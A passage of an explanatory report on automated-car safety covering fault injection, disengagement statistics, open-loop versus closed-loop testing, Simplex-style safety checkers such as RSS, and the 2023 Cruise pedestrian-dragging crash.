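δ = distance the car can travel without hitting anything − distance it needs to stop.

In one example, a car travelling at 33.5 metres per second (about 75 mph) has a safety margin, δ, of 20 metres until another driver changes lanes and cuts it to 2 metres. At that moment, a fault raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6. The car speeds up, δ falls below zero, and even maximum braking can't prevent a crash. The same fault would probably have been harmless a few seconds earlier.

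Random injection rarely hits such a moment. To search for them, the researchers built a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how some quantities influence others. They based its layout on the driving software, so that the software's picture of the road affected the plan, the plan affected the commands, and the commands affected the car's motion. The search had four steps:

1. Run each scenario without faults and record every value.
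2. For each frame, replace one value in the Bayesian network with a false one and calculate the car's most likely speed and heading at the next step.
3. Work out the new stopping distance, and keep any fault that turns a positive δ into zero or less.
4. Inject those faults in the simulator to see whether they really cause a hazard.

Testing every combination of 41 fault types and 2,400 frames would have taken 615 days for each of the three Apollo scenarios. The Bayesian method picked out 561 critical faults in under four hours, and simulating them took about 54 more hours. In simulation, 460 of these faults caused hazards, 95% of which were accidents involving a pedestrian. All 460 occurred in 68 of the 7,200 frames across the three scenarios.

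Some dangerous frames came just as the software first detected a pedestrian, when deleting or relabelling that person was enough to cause an accident. Others came as the car started to brake, when a false command could make it accelerate. Losing the lane markings became dangerous in turns with no vehicle ahead to follow. In one scenario, all the other vehicles were in another lane, and the method found no critical faults.

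The comparison with random injection somewhat overstates the Bayesian method's advantage. By these numbers, a fault drawn at random from the same list would cause a hazard at least once in about 640 tries on average, so 5,000 draws should have found several. The random trials probably found none because many of them injected milder faults, such as a flipped bit instead of a value forced to its maximum. The experiment also does not measure how often such extreme faults occur in real cars. But it is good evidence that the danger is concentrated in a few moments, which ordinary test driving may easily miss.

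DriveAV coped better than Apollo when Jha and colleagues corrupted the lane and obstacle data. They attribute this partly to a separate network in DriveAV that detected only drivable space, so it could still find a clear path when the main detector had the wrong label or distance for an obstacle. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same idea as a graph in which each link passes on a fault with some probability, and a missed obstacle gets through only if both detectors fail.

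More recent experiments inject a wider range of faults. *FaultGene* (2026) delays sensor data, misaligns sensors and flips bits in a test rig that includes real computing hardware. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, corrupted high-level commands so that a simulated car might skip a required checkpoint or enter a restricted area. Monitors that checked only for collisions and similar dangers detected none of these faults in 108 drives each, because the car could go to the wrong place while still driving safely.

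### Errors in California's road tests

Simulations can't show which errors are common on real roads. California requires companies that test automated cars to report crashes and disengagements (when control passes from the software to the test driver). *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) analysed reports covering 1,116,605 miles, 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents.

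They sorted the disengagements by keywords in the companies' descriptions and attributed 64% to machine learning. Perception errors, such as missed traffic lights and lane markings, made up about 44% of the total, and planning errors made up about 20%. Roughly a third came from computer problems such as frozen software or failed sensors. In most cases, the computer was running but had misread the road or chosen a poor response, which a check for crashed software would not catch.

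These percentages are rough because each company used its own wording and its own definition of failure, and some may have underreported. Banerjee and colleagues left Tesla out of this calculation because it gave no usable cause for 98% of its disengagements.

Two crashes in Mountain View, California, would be hard to classify as plain software failures. In one, a Waymo prototype decided to yield to a pedestrian but didn't stop. The test driver took over and braked, and a car changing lanes behind ran into the prototype. In the other, a prototype stopped before a right turn, then crept forward to give its sensors a view of the cross traffic. The driver behind thought it was completing the turn, moved off and hit it. Legally, the other drivers were at fault both times, but the prototypes' slow or confusing behaviour helped create the situations those drivers misjudged.

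The test cars had one accident for every 127 disengagements, so handing control to the test driver usually worked. Drivers responded to an alert in 0.85 seconds on average. This is some evidence that a human check can succeed, but these drivers were trained employees whose job was to watch the road. Their reaction times also rose slightly as the cars covered more miles, although the correlations were weak (0.19 for Waymo and 0.11 for Mercedes-Benz).

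Banerjee and colleagues also calculated that the automated cars had 15 to 4,000 times as many accidents per mile as human drivers. That comparison is much less reliable because their figure for human drivers covered only crashes on highways and freeways, while test companies had to report every collision on any road. In more than 80% of the test-car accidents, the vehicles' speeds differed by less than 10 mph, and nobody was seriously hurt.

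### High scores and failed turns

Compounding error matters especially for end-to-end models, which plan directly from sensor data and mostly learn by imitation. Developers test these models in two ways. An open-loop test scores the model's plan for a recorded scene without carrying it out. In a closed-loop test, a simulator carries out the plan and generates what the car would see next. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that open-loop tests can't measure accumulating errors or the ability to recover, because the model's actions don't affect what follows.

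Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared open-loop and closed-loop scores for seven models. The traditional open-loop measure is the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path. Its rank correlation with closed-loop driving scores was only −0.36, where −1 would mean that a smaller distance always went with better driving. The model with the smallest distance had the second-worst driving score.

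NAVSIM, a newer open-loop benchmark, instead scores a four-second plan on factors such as collisions, staying on the road and making progress. Its correlation with closed-loop scores was 0.90 across eight models, a large improvement, although the sample is small. The collision component alone had a correlation of just 0.45, compared with 0.83 for progress, partly because the closed-loop score penalises slow driving. A high closed-loop score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a car is safe.

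Open-loop and closed-loop scores also differ for reasons other than compounding error. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* notes that a good plan often loses points in open-loop tests because it differs from the human's, while closed-loop results depend on the simulator and on the controller that turns plans into steering. Researchers need to follow individual failures to show that compounding error explains part of the difference.

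*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading driving models on ordinary turns at junctions. The models produced acceptable plans for 86% to 95% of the turns in NAVSIM. When they had to drive turns in three realistic simulators, they completed only 9% to 68%, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the rule for passing was more lenient. Replays of recorded human drives passed 88% to 100% of the time. The models' cars most often failed by leaving the road or hitting something beside it. Collisions with other vehicles made up about a tenth of the failures.

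The researchers then started the same turn from eight slightly different positions or speeds. A model often passed from some starts and failed from others, but the passing and failing runs looked much alike until the car entered the junction, where the failing car's heading began to drift.

To test this explanation, the researchers rotated the car by 4 degrees at the junction entrance. This made three models fail between 18% and 32% of the turns they had otherwise passed, but only when the car was rotated towards one particular side. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres had almost no effect. The researchers also took 71 failed turns and corrected each of the model's plans by the car's current heading error, typically less than 2 degrees. With this correction, 36 of the turns succeeded, compared with three when a correction of the same size was made in a random direction.

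Gao and colleagues also tried DAgger on a lane-keeping model from openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system. The original model passed 19% of the turns in one simulator. Training on recorded human drives raised this to 51%, and further training in the simulator raised it to 76%. The simulator training included situations the model had reached by itself. Leaving out those situations lowered the pass rate by 9 to 15 percentage points in the three simulators.

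Pushing the car off course and training the model to return was less useful. The model learned to correct for the pushes, but it completed no more turns on its own than a model trained for the same length of time without them. This fits the theory well, because the training data needs to include the mistakes a model actually makes, which may differ from those its developers imagine.

These were research models, and the results may not carry over to commercial robotaxis. The results also depended on the test equipment. On one simulator, the researchers' own model passed half as many turns with a different controller. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) adds that closed-loop testing is limited to simulation for safety reasons. But because Gao and colleagues changed one thing at a time, their experiments are strong evidence that small, uncorrected heading errors caused many of the failures.

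### When there are no boxes to inspect

Gao and colleagues could locate the failures only from outside the models, by turning the car or altering its plans. They did not find out what inside the models made the corrections too small. After the Tempe crash, investigators could read the software's classifications and predictions. Without these intermediate outputs, they would have had the sensor data and the car's commands but no record of how the software got from one to the other.

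Fault injection also becomes harder. DriveFI injects faults by changing named values, such as an obstacle's class or distance. An engineer can't corrupt an obstacle's distance if the model never calculates that distance as a separate value.

End-to-end models have advantages. They don't have to reduce a scene to a few numbers before passing it to the next module, and in a system without labels, a label change can't reset a pedestrian's history. Improving them may also take little retraining, since Gao and colleagues changed only 5% of the openpilot model's parameters. But an end-to-end model may still lose track of a pedestrian internally, without a visible label change to reveal the error.

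An independent check on such a model may have no list of objects to read, so it has to build its own picture of the road. This takes more work, but it keeps the check's inputs separate from the model's.

### Six patterns of escalation

The crashes and experiments so far suggest that errors commonly grow in six ways, each of which needs a different kind of check.

| Pattern | How the error grows | Example | What could interrupt it |
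|---|---|---|---|
| Lost history | The software discards measurements that would have corrected it | Uber's software resetting Herzberg's track | A second tracker that doesn't depend on labels |
| Wrong category | A wrong label leads to a wrong prediction | The pedestrians relabelled by DriveFI | A detector that looks only for clear road |
| Delayed response | The room to stop runs out while the system waits | Uber's one-second hold on braking | A separate brake that acts on distance and speed |
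| Harmful recovery action | The response to one danger creates another | The Waymo test driver who braked and was hit from behind | A check of the surroundings before and during the manoeuvre |
| Misled human | A person acts on a false impression of what the machine is doing | The driver who thought a creeping prototype was completing its turn | Clearer signals, or information from a separate source |
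| One fault copied across a fleet | Every car with the same software has the same weakness | Uber's test cars, which all used the same tracking rules | Gradual release, and someone with the power to stop the fleet |

One crash can combine several patterns, as lost history and delayed braking did in Tempe.

A fault copied across a fleet can do great harm without getting any worse inside a single car. Suppose a fault causes a dangerous error once every 500,000 miles. A person driving 12,500 miles a year would experience that error about once in 40 years. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each cover 200 miles a day would experience it every two and a half days. The company could fix every car with one update, but to prevent the next error it would have to recognise that the first came from a fault shared by the whole fleet and act in time.

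## Building a second system that can overrule the first

A separate system on the car could interrupt several of these patterns if it can overrule the main software. Engineers first built such systems for factories and aircraft, where a machine's condition is easier to measure than street traffic.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

The best-known design, Simplex, came from a problem with upgrades. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) described factories that kept outdated software because a faulty update could halt production. The usual safeguard was to run copies of one program on several computers and take a majority vote. But upgraded copies were outvoted if they were in the minority, and if they were in the majority, the system used their output even when a new bug had made it wrong.

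Simplex instead pairs a complex, high-performance controller with a simple one that engineers trust. The two can give different outputs as long as both meet the same safety requirements. Sha and colleagues compare this to an airliner, where the pressurised cabin and the oxygen masks work differently but both keep passengers alive.

A rule determines which controller is in charge. Engineers divide the machine's possible states into operational states, in which it works normally; mishap states, in which it causes damage or injury; and hazardous states in between. The safety margin is the shortest distance from normal operation to a mishap. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains that the monitor works out what state a command would lead to and rejects the command if that state might be unstable. It doesn't have to judge whether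 the command is the best one, or even correct.

The simple backup controller has to take over while it can still prevent a crash. Suppose a car is travelling at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h) and the backup can brake at only 4 m/s². The backup needs 24.5 metres to stop the car, so it has to take over at least that far from an obstacle, even if the main system could brake twice as hard and stop in about 12 metres.

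Sha's clearest example is a program that sorts lists. A fast but unproven program does the sorting, while a small proven routine prevents it from adding, deleting or altering any items. The routine then reads the result once to check that it is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow, proven program sorts the list instead. The combination always gives the right answer, however bad the fast program is, because checking a sorted list is much easier than sorting one. Driving has no such easy test, because checking that a road is clear can be nearly as hard as finding a path along it.

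Sha and colleagues demonstrated Simplex on a computer that balanced an upside-down pendulum. They invited audiences to rewrite the controller while it ran and to insert any bugs. By their account, the changes could improve the balancing but never make it worse. The Boeing 777 has a similar design. Its normal flight software is new and complex, but its secondary controller is based on the control laws of the 747, which by 2008 had been in use for over 25 years.

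These are good precedents, but Simplex assumes that the system can observe the state of whatever it controls. Sensors can measure a pendulum's angle directly, whereas a car has to infer from camera images and laser points whether a person is ahead, and that inference may be the part that fails.

### Doer, checker and fallback

Designers of automated cars usually divide the work among three parts. The "doer" plans the driving, the "checker" evaluates its plans, and the "fallback" brings the car to a minimal risk condition. Salako and Muhammad describe a layout in which a selector can forward the doer's commands, reject them or hand control to the fallback.

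The checker can meet stricter standards than the doer because its job is smaller. Meeting the strictest level of ISO 26262 is expensive, and it may be impossible for a doer based on machine learning. Aslam and colleagues point out that nobody can write down what every pedestrian looks like pixel by pixel, so there is no complete specification to test against. But engineers can specify a rule for the checker, such as "brake if the gap is shorter than this", and sometimes prove that a program follows it.

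Aviation already works this way. Sha describes an autopilot certified to Level A, the strictest software standard, that takes steering commands from a flight guidance system certified only to Level C. The guidance system is too complex to certify any higher.

The arrangement fails if the doer can disable the checker. Sha therefore requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part always runs on time. In the 1995 design, engineers could give the safety program priority on the processor, so a runaway main program couldn't use up all the computing time. The safety program also handled the main program's communication with the rest of the system. On a car, a checker has full authority only if every command the doer sends to the brakes and steering passes through it.

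*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes a "small trusted base" of parts that must work, made up of the checker, the sensor hardware, the low-level controls and the actuators that move the car. In one version of this approach, the doer has to submit evidence with every action, and the checker tests that evidence against a fixed safety argument. The checker can stay small because it doesn't need to interpret the whole scene by itself.

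### A following distance that a computer can check

The most widely discussed set of rules for a checker is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) while working at Mobileye, which makes driver assistance and automated driving technology. They argued that road testing alone could never provide enough evidence that a car is safe. Showing that it causes no more than one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and the testing would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

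RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics. The first is not to hit someone from behind. Suppose the car in front brakes hard without warning, and the car behind takes a moment to respond, perhaps speeding up in the meantime, before it brakes more gently. The minimum safe gap between them is

d_min = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² ÷ (2 × b_min) − v_f² ÷ (2 × b_max),

or zero if the result is negative. The example values here are illustrative.

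| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v_r | Speed of the rear car | 14 m/s |
| v_f | Speed of the front car | 14 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| a | Most the rear car may accelerate during that time | 2 m/s² |
| b_min | Least the rear car then brakes | 4 m/s² |
| b_max | Most the front car brakes | 8 m/s² |

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before braking, the third gives its braking distance, and the last gives the distance the front car covers while stopping:

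- before braking: 14 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 7.25 metres
- rear car braking: 15² ÷ 8 ≈ 28.1 metres
- front car braking: 14² ÷ 16 ≈ 12.3 metres

The safe gap is therefore 7.25 + 28.1 − 12.3 ≈ 23 metres, or about 1.7 seconds of driving.

RSS also specifies what to do when the gap becomes too short. During the response time, the rear car may not accelerate at more than a. After that it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and it may not set off again while the gap is unsafe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following these rules never hits the car in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_max. A checker can apply the rule to each nearby vehicle separately and use the strictest limit, which keeps the calculation quick. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) expressed this car-following rule, and a similar one for oncoming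 cars, as formal models with a safety theorem for each.

The choice of values matters as much as the proof. The gap in the example grows to about 35 metres if the response time is one second, or if b_max is infinite. An infinite b_max assumes every moving car could stop instantly, and traffic could hardly flow under such a rule. But if the front car can actually brake at 10 m/s², the gap should have been nearly 26 metres, and a rear car that did the least the rule required would hit it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values because they determine what a driver may reasonably assume about others.

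The rule also depends on accurate perception. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues first develop their driving policy on the assumption that sensor information "faithfully represents the world around us". They deal with sensing errors separately, by having at least two independent subsystems able to detect any object. In the example, if the sensors measure the front car's speed as 14 m/s when it is really 10, the calculated gap is 6 metres too short. If they miss the car, the rule requires no gap.

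### Why an accurate checker brakes for nothing

Even a very accurate checker will intervene wrongly far more often than rightly if real emergencies are rare. Suppose, again for illustration, that the checker makes ten decisions a second and gets 99.9% of them right, whether or not there is an emergency. One decision in a million concerns a real emergency that the doer is mishandling. The expected results for a million decisions, or about 28 hours of driving, are as follows.

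| | Checker brakes | Checker allows the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Real emergency (1 decision) | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| No emergency (999,999 decisions) | 1,000 | 998,999 |

The checker brakes needlessly 36 times an hour, or about 1,000 times for each time it brakes correctly. Catching more real emergencies would barely change that ratio. For half its interventions to be justified, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million.

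Needless braking can cause a crash. Suppose an automated car is travelling at 14 m/s, and a driver 14 metres behind it at the same speed takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the automated car suddenly brakes at 8 m/s², the driver needs a gap of about 25 metres and will hit it. If it slows at 3 m/s² instead, 7 metres is enough. A design that starts with gentle braking therefore does less harm in a false alarm, but the car needs more distance to stop for a real hazard.

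Designers can also require several alarms in a row before the system responds. Waiting for three would delay the response by 0.2 seconds, or 2.8 metres at this speed. If the checker's errors were independent, three consecutive false alarms would occur only once in a billion tries. But a cloud of exhaust that causes one false alarm will probably cause the next two as well, which is the same common-cause problem that undermines duplicate safeguards. Waiting longer filters out more of these false alarms but uses up the time needed to stop, as Uber's one-second delay did in Tempe.

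In principle, the right threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. If p is the probability that an emergency is real, braking is worthwhile when

p > harm of needless braking ÷ (harm of needless braking + harm of failing to brake).

If failing to brake in an emergency is 1,000 times as harmful as braking needlessly, the checker should brake whenever the probability of an emergency exceeds about 0.1%. About 0.1% of the alarms in the example are correct, so the harm prevented by each correct alarm could roughly equal the harm caused by 1,000 false ones. But few passengers would tolerate 36 sudden stops an hour. A missed emergency mostly harms the person in the road, not the company's customers, so a company that chooses its own threshold may set it too high.

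### When the checker uses the doer's object list

The simplest way to build a checker is to give it the list of objects the doer has detected, but then it also misses any pedestrian the doer missed. Proving the checker's code correct doesn't help, because the proof assumes the list is correct.

Wrong information from the first system can mislead a checker as badly as missing information. In Tempe, a checker that relied on Uber's predictions of Elaine Herzberg's path would have had no reason to brake until 1.5 seconds before the crash, however strict its rules. Volvo's emergency braking, which Uber had disabled, did not depend on those predictions.

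An earlier design by Bansal and colleagues, Perception Simplex, gives the checker its own obstacle detector. It groups lidar points by their geometry and uses no machine learning, so engineers can work out when it must succeed. Detection is certain, within the limits of the proof, if

y ≥ kx + b,

where y is the obstacle's height, x is its distance, and k and b depend on the lidar and the settings. Distant objects have to be taller because the gaps between laser beams widen with distance.

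This condition limits the car's speed. Suppose, using invented values, that k is 0.02 and b is 0.2 metres, the checker responds in half a second, and the car brakes at 4 m/s². The detector is then certain to find an obstacle 1 metre high from 40 metres away, and the car can stop in that distance from 58 km/h. For an obstacle half a metre high, the range falls to 15 metres and the speed to 33 km/h. A car can drive faster, but it is then no longer guaranteed to stop in time for every obstacle of that height.

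### Using the doer's information safely

Perception Simplex also brakes too much. It detects that something is there but doesn't classify it, and without lane information it may stop for a parked car in the next lane. The doer usually has good lane information, but safety standards discourage a checker from relying on the output of machine learning that nobody can verify.

Synergistic Simplex, which Bansal and colleagues published in 2026, relaxes this restriction. In their graph of how errors spread, whether the checker may use a function's output depends on how that function is connected to the doer's obstacle detector:

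- It may use a function that neither feeds the obstacle detector nor depends on it, such as lane detection.
- It may not use a function that feeds the obstacle detector, because one error there could defeat both the detector and the checker.
- The proof excludes functions that depend on the obstacle detector, because connecting them to the checker would create a loop that the analysis doesn't cover.

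Under these conditions, a failure of the doer's obstacle detector alone still can't cause a collision. If lane detection fails too, the guarantee no longer applies. If both functions are faulty and each relevant connection passes on an error half the time, the chance of a dangerous result is 75% with no checker, 50% with Perception Simplex and 62.5% with Synergistic Simplex. Synergistic Simplex gives up some protection against double failures in return for less needless braking.

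The weak point is the definition of "independent", under which lane and obstacle detection can be independent even though they use the same sensor data. In the tests, a single neural network also produced both. Low sun or an unfamiliar street could make both wrong at once, and the checker's borrowed information would then be unreliable just when it was needed. The proof also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles don't move, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian crossing the road.

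Bansal and colleagues tested the design only in simulation. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the doer's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the unprotected car crashed in all ten runs, while both checkers stopped it every time. No car crashed when the obstacle was beside the lane, but Perception Simplex let the car finish only one run in ten. Synergistic Simplex raised that to seven, mostly by easing off the throttle instead of braking.

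In a separate simulator, the checker sent the position of the missed obstacle back to the doer so it could replan. The car finished its route in 29 of 39 runs, when the planner began changing lanes early enough. The driving model in the first simulator couldn't accept such corrections, so Bansal and colleagues never tested both directions of communication together. These results are reasonable evidence that a checker can become less disruptive without losing its basic protection, but the clear weather and empty roads made the task easy.

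### Comparing a camera with a lidar on a real car

Aslam and colleagues fitted their Connected Dependability Cage to a real Volkswagen ID.3. Its Function Monitor compares the objects that different perception models detect within a zone around the car. The zone changes with the car's speed, steering angle and braking distance, and ignoring objects beyond it avoids many unnecessary alarms. The engineers used a hazard analysis to decide how much disagreement between the models to permit.

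In a car park in Germany, researchers put a box bearing a picture of a car in the path of a Volkswagen. The camera model classified the picture as a truck, while the lidar model detected no vehicle. When the box entered the monitored zone, the monitor registered the mismatch and triggered an emergency stop.

With three or more models, the system could exclude one that disagreed with the majority. The test car had only two, so a disagreement showed that one was wrong but not which one. More seriously, the monitor detects no disagreement if both models miss the same object.

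The "Anomaly Monitor" detects scenes unlike those in the training data. It flagged a person lying in the road because the posture was unfamiliar, and the car stopped. After Aslam and colleagues retrained the perception model on a recording of the scene, the model recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm. This shows how a fleet could learn from unusual events, but the second test was much easier because the scene was already in the training data.

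Both tests were demonstrations, and Aslam and colleagues reported no rates of missed dangers or false alarms. The emergency stops worked on a real car, but the team had not yet tested switching to the backup perception path, which uses no machine learning. There is therefore no evidence yet that the car could keep driving safely on its backup.

### When detection comes before a cure

A checker also needs a fallback that works. Tsai and Hariri considered faulty commands that could send a car to the wrong place without endangering it. Before the car carries out a command, their monitor predicts several steps ahead to check whether the car would still be safe and able to reach its remaining checkpoints without entering a restricted area or running out of fuel. If not, the car slows down and stays in its lane.

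In 108 simulated drives with randomised faults, the car completed its task 73% of the time with this monitor and 44% without a monitor. The uncertainty was about 9 percentage points either way. A simpler monitor that checked only the current situation detected faults in 41% of drives but didn't improve the success rate, because it usually reacted after the chance to recover had passed.

Looking further ahead gave the car more time, and its success rate rose from 52% with a one-step prediction to 72% with four steps, then levelled off. In separate drives without faults, the monitor rejected 1% of good commands at one step and 8% at four. The rate reached 11% at six steps but fell to 2% at eight, which suggests the sample was too small to show how the prediction horizon affects false alarms.

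Tsai and Hariri also examined 30 drives that failed despite the predictive monitor. The fallback had started in all 30 but had not prevented the failure, and 24 of the drives involved a failure of basic driving safety. Heavy traffic was a factor in 21. Detecting more faults would have helped in some of these drives, but the greater need was for a fallback that could do more than slow the car in its lane. These results come only from a simplified highway simulator, so the percentages don't predict how a real car would perform.

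### What a monitor's record can prove

Companies need to know how often a checker fails on the road, but false alarms are hard to count. If the checker brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad explain that an assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, using data from before it and a simulation of how other road users would have behaved. The accuracy of the reconstruction is limited by the accuracy of the simulation.

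A cautious statistical method can measure how much it matters when a log doesn't separate false alarms from missed dangers. The method finds the lowest confidence consistent with an assessor's evidence. In one example, the assessor begins 90% confident that the monitor has met a target of about one error in 9 billion decisions, and needs to be 95% confident that its error rate is within a chosen limit.

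The type of log makes no difference as long as the monitor makes no errors. But suppose it makes its first error after about 900 billion correct decisions. To regain 95% confidence, the assessor then needs roughly 10 billion more correct decisions if the log is vague, or about 10 trillion if it gives the type of error. At ten decisions a second, that would take about 32 years of continuous driving with the vague log and 32,000 years with the more detailed one.

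An assessor needs more evidence when the log is more detailed, because a good monitor might almost never make one particular kind of error. If the log shows that kind of error, it is strong evidence that the monitor is not good, which the assessor would miss with a vague log that doesn't distinguish kinds of error. If the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor would never make that kind of error, no number of later successes can restore the lost confidence.

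When the error types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating confidence for every possible mix of errors and using the lowest value. They also warn against treating successive decisions as independent, because a long run without errors may mean only that the car was driving in easy conditions. In their model, if there is enough doubt about independence, confidence can eventually fall as the error-free run gets longer.

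This mathematical analysis uses an invented log and example confidence targets, with no road data, and it doesn't estimate how reliable any existing monitor is. But it gives companies a reason to record the type of every error, the software version, the driving conditions and the sensor data leading up to each decision, because an assessor may not be able to recover those details later.

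## The Cruise pedestrian dragging in San Francisco, 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi in San Francisco tried to pull over with a woman trapped underneath it and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a company about 79% owned by General Motors (GM). The car carried no passengers or safety driver. A human driver in a Nissan had hit the woman first, throwing her into the robotaxi's path, and then fled.

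Cruise and GM hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to examine how Cruise had dealt with the authorities after the crash. Cruise also hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) released both reports in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid rides. Neither firm assessed Cruise's wider safety practices, and Exponent's report is heavily redacted. Philip Koopman, one of the experts who had testified against Toyota, reviewed both reports without outside funding. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) merged their timelines and found more problems with the car than Exponent had.

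### A collision in the next lane

The robotaxi and the Nissan had been waiting side by side at a red light, with the robotaxi on the right. Both set off on green. The woman then entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked across the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, apparently because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds from impact | Robotaxi's speed (mph) | Event |
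|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | The woman steps into the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane |
| −4.8 | About 15 | The software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan are consistent with a collision |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −2.0 | 17.6 | The software loses its steady track of her |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
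| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | 18.6 | The robotaxi hits her |
| 1.78 | 0 | It stops |
| 1.83 | 0 | It moves off again, reaching up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | 0 | It stops for good |

The robotaxi detected the woman 38 seconds before impact, labelled her correctly and tracked her across the street. But its software used its predictions only to check whether she or the Nissan would get in the robotaxi's way. Exponent found that the software did not consider whether they might hit each other. So although the robotaxi had nearly five seconds' notice of a likely collision in the next lane, it kept accelerating.

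A rule to slow down whenever two nearby road users are on course to collide would have needed no new sensors. It would slow the car for many near misses, but easing off the accelerator is much less disruptive than an emergency stop.

Koopman also objects to how the robotaxi approached the crosswalk. Its speed more than doubled in the 2.6 seconds that the woman was in its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take any other action needed to keep that person safe. The second option makes it debatable whether the robotaxi broke the law, but the extra speed left less time to deal with a surprise.

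### Less than a second to brake

The woman tumbled over the Nissan's bonnet and roof for about 1.7 seconds, while the robotaxi's software repeatedly lost and regained track of her. When she landed in the robotaxi's lane, the car was 6.55 metres from the point where it would hit her. Exponent calculated that braking at that moment, 0.78 seconds before impact, would have avoided contact altogether. A rough check supports this, using the 1.1 to 1.2 seconds that Exponent allows for braking to a stop:

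- speed when she landed: 18.4 mph ≈ 8.2 metres per second
- distance covered while braking: 8.2 × 1.15 ÷ 2 ≈ 4.7 metres
- distance to spare: 6.55 − 4.7 ≈ 1.8 metres, or about 0.2 seconds of travel

The brakes need most of that 0.2 seconds to take effect, so the software would have had to order full braking the instant she landed. Instead, it took about half a second. Koopman is right that stopping in time was physically possible, but on these figures the software had no time to decide.

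The robotaxi would have had much more time to stop if it had reacted to the first collision. When the Nissan hit the woman, the robotaxi was about 23 metres from the eventual point of impact and could have stopped in a little over 6 metres. The software could have taken two seconds to respond and still avoided her. Exponent nevertheless states in its summary that the impact "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the first collision, which is hard to reconcile with the firm's own numbers.

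Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. It allowed 2 to 3 seconds for a driver to react to an unexpected hazard at night, added the braking time, and got a total longer than the 2.9 seconds available. But a braking car takes longer to reach the point of impact. If the last chance to avoid her by braking was 0.78 seconds before impact, a driver who reacted in 2 seconds would have stopped just before hitting her. Most drivers in Exponent's range would have been too slow, so the conclusion is probably right for a typical driver. Koopman objects that the analysis keeps changing its standard of comparison, from a highly capable robot to an immature one to an ordinary human. The industry promises better sensors and faster reactions than people have, so matching a typical driver is a low standard.

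The software braked when it detected "occupied space" ahead, without first identifying what was there. This was an improvement on the Uber car in Tempe, but the braking came too late to cut the speed by more than half a mile per hour. A checker that relied on the main software's tracks would have lost track of the woman too. The check most likely to help at this stage was a separate obstacle detector that could brake immediately, although it would cause more false alarms.

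### Why the car moved off again

After a collision, Cruise's software chose between several responses, including an emergency stop, in which the car stayed where it was, and an "outermost lane stop", in which it moved to the edge of the road first. The choice depended partly on what the car had hit and where the impact was on the car. Cruise cautiously treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so losing the woman's label didn't affect that part of the choice.

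The software misjudged the location of the impact, which it inferred from the movements of nearby objects just beforehand. The woman was lying so low and so close to the car that the lidar could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The system therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, recorded a side impact, and chose the milder response of pulling over.

Even then, the robotaxi should have stayed where it was, because it had already stopped in the outermost lane. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the position and searched for another. The car moved off about a twentieth of a second after stopping. If either the map or the software's estimate of the impact location had been correct, the dragging would probably not have happened.

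The car had other evidence that something was wrong. A wheel had run over the woman, triggering the anti-lock brakes. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, and the software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them. About two seconds into the pullover, the traction control activated because her body was resisting the car's motion.

The robotaxi stopped because its software mistakenly detected a mechanical fault. Its left rear wheel had turned so differently from the others that the software registered a malfunction 5.8 seconds after impact and ended the trip. Exponent calls this an immediate stop, but Koopman notes that the setting made the car slow down gradually, and it took another three seconds to stop. Without the wheel slip, the car might have dragged the pedestrian up to 100 feet, so a monitor meant for mechanical faults happened to limit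 her injuries.

Exponent found no broken hardware and no software fault in the narrow sense. The program may have done what its designers specified, but their specification did not cover a person under the car.

### The case for pulling over, and for waiting

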